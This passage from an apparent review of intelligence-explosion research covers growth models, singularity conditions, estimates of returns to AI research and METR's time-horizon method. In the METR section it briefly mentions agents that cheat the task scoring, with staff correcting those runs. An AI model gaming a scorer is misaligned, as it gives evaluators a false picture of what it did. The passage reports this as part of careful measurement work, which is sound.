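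The economist Michael Kremer used the same approach before it was applied to AI, in a 1993 model that Sandberg describes. In the model, technology determines how many people the world can feed, and the number of people determines how fast technology improves. World population then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which means p = 2. Kremer found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population for most of history, until the slowdown that Thorstad cites began around 1970. The link between technology and the number of researchers is more direct for AI, because a company can run extra copies of a system as soon as it has the computing power.

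Some growth economists rule out p above 1 on principle. They argue that knowledge can't become infinite at a finite date, and that it can't have started from nothing at a finite date either, which leaves p = 1 as the only option. Sandberg objects that this argument requires a very simplified equation to hold for all time.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of A. If the speed of progress can be any function of A, written f(A), there are two separate thresholds:

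- Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed level.
- A singularity requires the total time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity to be finite. Each small step up takes the size of the step divided by the speed f(A), so the total is the integral of 1/f(A).

If A grows at the rate A log(A), each doubling of A adds the same amount to its proportional growth rate, so successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity. A grows as a double exponential, the kind of curve Kurzweil saw in his data. If the logarithm is squared, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so A becomes infinite in a finite time.

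Moravec, a roboticist, had found this boundary between exponential growth and a singularity two decades earlier. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he modelled "world knowledge" and the computer speed it makes possible. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. Computers then improve exponentially, as in Moore's law, if humans add knowledge at a steady rate, but there is a singularity if computers do the research. He thought this assumption too optimistic, since much new knowledge merely makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. When computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total power grows as the square of knowledge, which produces a singularity. Moravec had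 not expected a singularity in the range between these two cases.

The form A log(A) has some practical motivation. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because there are more colleagues to learn from, their total contribution is proportional to A log(A). Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, arguing that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. Still, even slight duplication of effort would push growth out of this narrow zone, and Ord would consider the zone of little importance if real feedback loops were continuous.

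### Loops that turn in steps

Feedback loops of self-improvement advance in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. An AI company likewise has to finish an improvement before the improved system can start on the next one. Ord calls the time each turn of the loop takes the *generation time*. It can be seconds when an agent rewrites its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

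If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, a singularity is impossible. Suppose a system starts with a score of 1, and each successor's score is the previous score plus its square. The scores run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule is the equation with p = 2, which reaches infinity after 1 unit of time. With discrete steps of a year each, the score passes three million after five years but remains finite at every later date. The last of those steps contains more than ten doublings, so the doubling time has fallen to about a month, and it keeps falling towards zero. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth but not of a singularity.

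Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. A loop that turns in steps produces a singularity if and only if both of the following hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. Capability grows without bound as the number of turns increases.

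If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, no number of generations can take it past that bound. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many generations finish by some fixed date, and capability has by then passed every finite level.

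Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the border is. In the first, each turn multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second has a singularity even though the gains in A are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because its generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for the nth turn.

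This loop can grow much more slowly at first than the one without a singularity. Suppose both start at A = 1 and the first turn takes a year. After four turns, which take just over two years, A is a number 620 digits long in the loop without a singularity. In this loop, A has grown by about 2 in that time, and it becomes infinite only after a century. The theorem classifies what happens in the limit, so a process without a singularity can still change the world much sooner than one that has one.

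### Solomonoff's example and a three-month floor

The clearest case of a shrinking generation time comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which considers what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. Ord gives a simple version. Suppose human-level AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

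Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because nobody can design, build and install new hardware any faster. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but after that each one takes 3 months.

| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 | 8 |
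| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

With the floor, growth settles at four doublings a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. The two columns are identical for the first three years and nine months. Even without a singularity, the speed has risen more than 500-million-fold after ten years.

Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years under human research alone, and faster as machines joined the research community. His equations then reached infinity at a date that depended on spending. If a year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much capacity as the entire human computer science community, this took about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that such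 results in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected at least a hundredfold growth instead. He also admitted that continued cost reductions would depend on technologies nobody had yet discovered.

How far generation times can fall depends on how fast training runs and experiments can become. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have already made both more efficient, so both could become progressively faster. Chan and colleagues add that a company can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. A tenfold gain in training efficiency could shorten a three-month run to about nine days, but only if the company uses the gain to train a model of the same capability rather than a more capable one. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation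 times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements soon.

### Phases and ceilings

A floor on generation time does not by itself limit the growth rate, because each turn could still bring a larger proportional gain than the last. If each turn multiplies capability by about the same factor, though, growth approaches a fixed exponential. Ord finds this plausible and expects that an intelligence explosion might then go through four phases:

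1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so this phase is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The last two phases together form an S-curve. In its standard equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, K is the ceiling and the second term slows growth as A approaches it. When A is 1% of K, growth is still 99% as fast as it would be without a ceiling, and when A is half of K, it is half as fast. This makes it very hard to estimate the ceiling from early growth.

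Ord lists several possible ceilings, at very different heights:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Silicon chips.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
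- **Neural networks.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm.
- **Training data.** Much of what people know has never been put into words, so AI systems may be unable to learn it from the data available.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI could make the process stall before it meets any of these limits.

An intelligence explosion would end with a nearly omniscient machine, the outcome people often picture, only if none of the lower limits stopped it first. Different explosions could also stop at different levels, depending on which limit each one reaches.

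If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. Growth would still be exponential, as it was before, but Ord considers the speed-up dangerous in itself.

### What A measures

The meaning of all these curves depends on what A stands for. Walsh noted that the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, so whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale. If A goes to infinity on some date, log(A) goes to infinity on the same date, and Ord shows that if two measures grow without bound together, either both have a singularity or neither does.

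One measure of a system can go to infinity while another stays finite, as in Ord's example of reliability. Engineers often report the average time between a system's failures. Suppose this time rises from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000. The chance of getting through a one-hour task without a failure rises from about 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. If the time between failures goes to infinity on a certain date, the success rate reaches 100% on that date, and nothing else remarkable has to happen. Ord compares this with the early mathematics of black holes, which contained an infinity at the event horizon that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

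The same problem affects the *time horizon* reported by the evaluation group METR, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. If that horizon became infinite, the agent would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test. The agent might still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might do much harder work with less compute. A rapidly rising time horizon is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity, in the mathematical sense or any other.

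### What the equations leave out

Most published models use efficiency for A because it is easier to measure than intelligence, so they describe Ord's labour explosion rather than growing intelligence. Ord sees these models as a kind of lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the AI workers already match human researchers in every part of the job. If they don't, L = CA may greatly overestimate research labour, because it treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

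Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress in two. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. He assumes that efficiency grows as A^η and that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ). With people and compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability does, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Research never becomes fully automated in this model, yet it can still accelerate without limit, provided the human share shrinks fast enough. Within any one task, however, many poor attempts still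 count as much as one excellent one.

A few forecasters model better judgement. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, describes a "taste-only singularity" in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model. In that scenario, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last.

Jones's equation also allows research to go at any speed given enough researchers, even though lambda reduces the value of extra ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and learn from the results in sequence. AI researchers would have to wait for experiments too, and a million of them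 would also need to avoid repeating one another's work. The outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep it rising.

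Solomonoff had argued the opposite in an afterthought to his 1985 essay. He thought that making a machine n times larger would make it much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to communicate in words. Trammell partly agrees. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, but he thinks this would be a large one-time improvement that raises the limit without removing it.

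The equations also treat AI progress as a single quantity, although AI will probably help with some parts of the work more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness can produce a temporary "growth spurt". If AI can improve only one of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, overall efficiency at most doubles, by the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without a similar acceleration in AI systems' usefulness elsewhere.

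Holding compute fixed, by contrast, understates growth, because better AI brings in revenue that can pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop alongside the technological ones. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a software loop that would fade by itself can still contribute to an explosion.

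## Estimates of how strong the feedback loop is

Researchers have only begun to measure the few quantities that determine whether these equations predict runaway growth or growth that dies out. Some estimate r, the returns to research effort, to find out whether progress would speed up once AI did all the research. Others estimate how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of the work. The two kinds of estimate can fall on opposite sides of the threshold without conflicting, because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and still produce runaway growth after full automation.

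### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Ho and Whitfill wrote for the research group Epoch AI. The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If doubling the input eventually makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. They measured input by counting the papers published each year in three subfields of AI, on the assumption that more papers mean more research. They then found the values of λ and β that best fit the two trends. The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models, the range 90% likely to contain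 the true value according to the analysis, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two subfields, computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), the interval extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of input, using OpenAI's own compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives input growth of about 1.15 a year in natural logarithms. Output, measured as software efficiency, roughly tripled each year, which is about 1.1 in the same units, so r is about 0.96.

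The more direct measure therefore gives an r just below the threshold and the paper counts give one above it, but neither measure is clearly better. OpenAI's staff also use ideas from universities, where research input has probably grown more slowly, and including university research would raise the estimate.

### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues averaged the results for the three subfields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. The growth rate of software quality A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software now doubles training efficiency. Nine doublings then take

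4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is 512 times as good and progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start.

The same calculation gives a very different result with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, values chosen here for illustration. r is then 0.7, well inside the widest of the three intervals, and each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Months with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months with λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
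|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 107 |
| Pace at the end | 11 times as fast | 6.5 times as slow |

In the pessimistic case, the same 512-fold improvement takes almost nine years, compared with a little under three and a half years if every doubling took 4.5 months.

The figure of 17 months is less reliable than the estimates of r behind it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, although λ can be at most 1 in Jones's equation. Ho and Whitfill call such exponents unrealistic and explain that the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately, but they hope that the ratio between them, r, is about right. This ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If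 both were half as large, r would be unchanged, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Ho and Whitfill assumed that the efficiency of language models triples each year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. If the first doubling takes 7.6 months instead of 4.5, the tenfold speed-up takes 29 months instead of 17. With the smaller exponents as well, it takes about four and a half years.

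Some of the other simplifications make the calculation too cautious. It starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join a staff of thousands. It also assumes the company gets no new chips throughout the period. A real company would keep buying chips, so in the pessimistic case progress would slow less than in the table.

### Compute and the size of experiments

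Chan and colleagues identify four frictions, but the calculation accounts only for diminishing returns, which β and λ represent. It leaves out limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are.

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the simplest formula economists use to combine two inputs, a 1% increase in labour always raises total research input by a fixed fraction of 1%, equal to labour's share of spending. For AI research that share is about a third, so r has to be divided by three if a company adds AI workers but no compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all of their estimates below 1, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6. This is the most serious problem for the 17-month figure, because Chan and colleagues hold compute fixed but use the values of r from before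 this division.

Dividing by three may be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this from prices in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If companies use a lot more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, the two are good substitutes. In the paper's baseline model they are substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could make up for a fixed stock of chips. In another version, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Compute and labour are then complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other, and a software-driven explosion stalls.

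Better algorithms do not automatically stop compute from limiting experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed for an experiment, it also lets a company train a model that would previously have required twice the compute it has. Experiments close to that new frontier then need as much compute as before.

Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle which version is right. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, which favours the baseline model. But some methods work well only in large models, so a small test could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. That estimate does not show whether a company with millions of AI researchers could find a way to do the experiments with less compute.

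Even if compute and labour are complements, research could speed up a lot before a lack of compute stops the acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which they are mildly complementary. Under this formula, with compute fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take 12 days. That is easily an intelligence explosion in the compression sense, but progress would slow down again once research input reached its ceiling, because nothing would then offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

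Chan and colleagues group data with compute. They expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In AI research, agents can make up some of the shortfall by generating their own data. Forethought's conclusion that data limits would slow an explosion but not stop it therefore seems more plausible for AI research than for fields such as biology.

### Stubborn tasks, slow processes and linked loops

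The evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is mostly theoretical. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled research as a network of fields that supply one another with better tools. They found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated for a long time. A two-field example shows how feedback loops that would each fade on their own can sustain each other.

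Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.6% faster and hardware research 0.5% faster, and that a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware research 0.6% faster and software research 0.5% faster. Growth accelerates only if a 1% improvement speeds up research by more than 1%. If only one field improves, its own research speeds up by just 0.6%, so its growth slows. But if both improve by 1%, research in each becomes 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1% faster, and growth in both accelerates. If the effect of each field on the other were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the total would be 0.9% and growth in both would slow. For larger networks with unequal effects, Davidson and colleagues put these percentages into a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the 1.1 here. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

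This makes an explosion possible under weaker conditions than the software loop alone would require, but the explosion would probably be slower because each cycle of the hardware loop takes longer. The result concerns growth to infinity in finite time, so it does not give a date for a more modest speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

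There is no direct evidence on slow processes either. In the 17-month calculation, however, each doubling from the third onwards takes less time than the longest current training runs, and the ninth takes only about 16 days. Unless the company found a way around long runs, Ord's generation time would limit the pace long before progress became ten times faster.

### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength, without assuming full automation. They do this by multiplying the elasticities along the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs changes by 1%. For example, if 1% better algorithms make AI systems 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.3%, then 1% better algorithms speed up research by 0.6% through the loop.

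After some rearrangement, AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is what Ho and Whitfill call r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, each doubling of training compute has been associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, this effect is an elasticity of 6.5.

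They have almost no evidence for the remaining elasticity, the research effort gained from capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be to keep the pace of progress from falling. The threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for every point on the index. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if replacing 4.7 with 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would add about 4.5 points, which at that rate would roughly double research effort, just enough to maintain the pace.

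According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models appeared that were trained to reason at length before answering. Better models alone would therefore have to multiply research productivity by about seven each year to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this requirement with what has happened since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop has a little over half the required strength.

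Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. People tend to be poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and engineers' labour is only part of what goes into research. But the estimate also depends on a return to research of 1. With the 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. So it is a reasonable best guess that the loop is too weak, but this is much less certain than the precise percentages make it look.

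The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value. A later sign comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the analysis.

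The pace of progress can double even when the loop is below the threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with half the threshold strength eventually doubles the growth rate of capabilities, provided that staff and compute keep growing as before. Without that growth in staff and compute, progress would slow down again.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Using the same model, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.8 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

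The difference most likely comes from the elasticity that measures how much research effort is gained from capability, for which there is almost no evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate it, using spending instead of surveys. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that one extra point on the index is worth about 15% to 30% more AI workers. The effect of those workers on research should be proportional to the share of the research budget that the company spends on running them, because a company that spends its money well will buy more of whatever contributes most.

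If that share is a tenth, one extra point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, which is the range Naam gives. Naam may have combined other figures, and no AI company has published the share. But he relies on OpenAI data to argue that the loop is weak, and spending data would naturally lead to a lower estimate than staff surveys.

If the survey's fourfold gain applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research input, total research effort has risen by a factor of about 1.6, not 4. This correction would also bring the survey result close to Naam's range.

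| How to estimate the effect of one extra point | Added research effort | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points, applied to all research | 9% | 1.8 times |
| The same gain, applied only to labour (a third of research input) | 2.9% | 5.3 times |
| Spending share of a tenth, one point worth 30% more AI workers | 3% | 5.1 times |
| Spending share of a tenth, one point worth 15% more AI workers | 1.5% | 10.3 times |

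All four rows use the same values for the other two elasticities. The first row is too optimistic as a description of the past two years, because engineers' productivity is not the same as research output. However, the spending method probably lags behind events. It assumes that companies have already found the best way to divide their budgets, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At that rate, a share measured in the spring could be badly out of date by the autumn, and Naam's factor of 5 to 10 would shrink as the share rose.

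By the spending method, if one extra point is worth 30% more AI workers, about half of the research budget would have to go towards running AI workers to reach the threshold. If a point is worth only 15% more, even the entire budget would barely be enough, unless the return to research is higher than 1.

### Weaknesses in the data

All of these estimates rely on crude measures of research effort. Counting papers leaves out work that companies keep secret, and the count depends on where one draws the boundaries of a subfield. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that the transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language papers would leave out that work, even though the estimate would include its benefit to language models. The true r is higher than the estimate if such outside work grew more slowly than the counted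 papers, and lower if it grew faster.

To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each subfield, so they assumed that software had improved at a constant pace. They think progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, in which case the assumption is wrong for the period that matters most.

A more fundamental difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Some of the apparent software progress may therefore depend on compute continuing to grow. In an extreme case, the available compute would set a limit on capability. If compute stayed fixed, any number of AI researchers could keep improving the algorithms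 after models reached that limit without making them more capable.

This would make existing estimates of r too high for a software-driven explosion, in which compute by definition hardly grows. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed amount of compute, they might find different methods. Estimates of r also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the estimates. It is not clear which of these errors is larger.

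The estimates are also less independent than they look. Parker Whitfill co-wrote the paper-count study, the study of compute bottlenecks and the calibration with the 15% threshold, and Naam uses the model from that calibration. Any agreement between the estimates is partly due to shared assumptions and data.

AI companies could fill many of the gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. So far, outsiders have no figures for spending on AI systems that do research. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers speed up.

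Measuring some of the missing numbers would require experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would directly test whether labour can replace compute. The experiment would be expensive, and only a few companies could run it at the scale of the largest models. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

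## Tests of AI agents on software and research tasks

Estimates of the feedback loop depend on how much research work AI agents can do. Controlled tests measure this more directly than a capability index does. Testers give an agent a task with a checkable result, often give human experts the same task, and count how often each succeeds.

The best-known measure from such tests is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are hard to interpret outside the benchmark. If a model's score rises from 60% to 75%, the model has clearly improved, but nobody can tell from the score what work it can now do. The time horizon instead describes a model's ability by the time a person would need for the same work, which is easier to understand.

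### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score.

Human experts then attempt most of the tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one expert one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

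Next, METR puts the AI model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent about six times on each task in the main set. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring and correct those results. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives 1/2 when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

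If an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, the formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

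### The readings so far

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
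| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows give the January 2026 figures. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, the median guess of Cotra, who now works at METR, was that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Less than two months later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

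From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. METR found a doubling time of 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year, for models released since 2023, and 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, for those released since 2024. Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling times for the same two periods were 165 and 109 days. The newer set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 faster.

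The result in the last row of the table is close to the limit of what the test can measure. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the result. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate its horizon, and the set has few that such a model cannot do. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those.

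METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier ones. At that pace, a horizon grows from 16 hours to 40 in just under five months.

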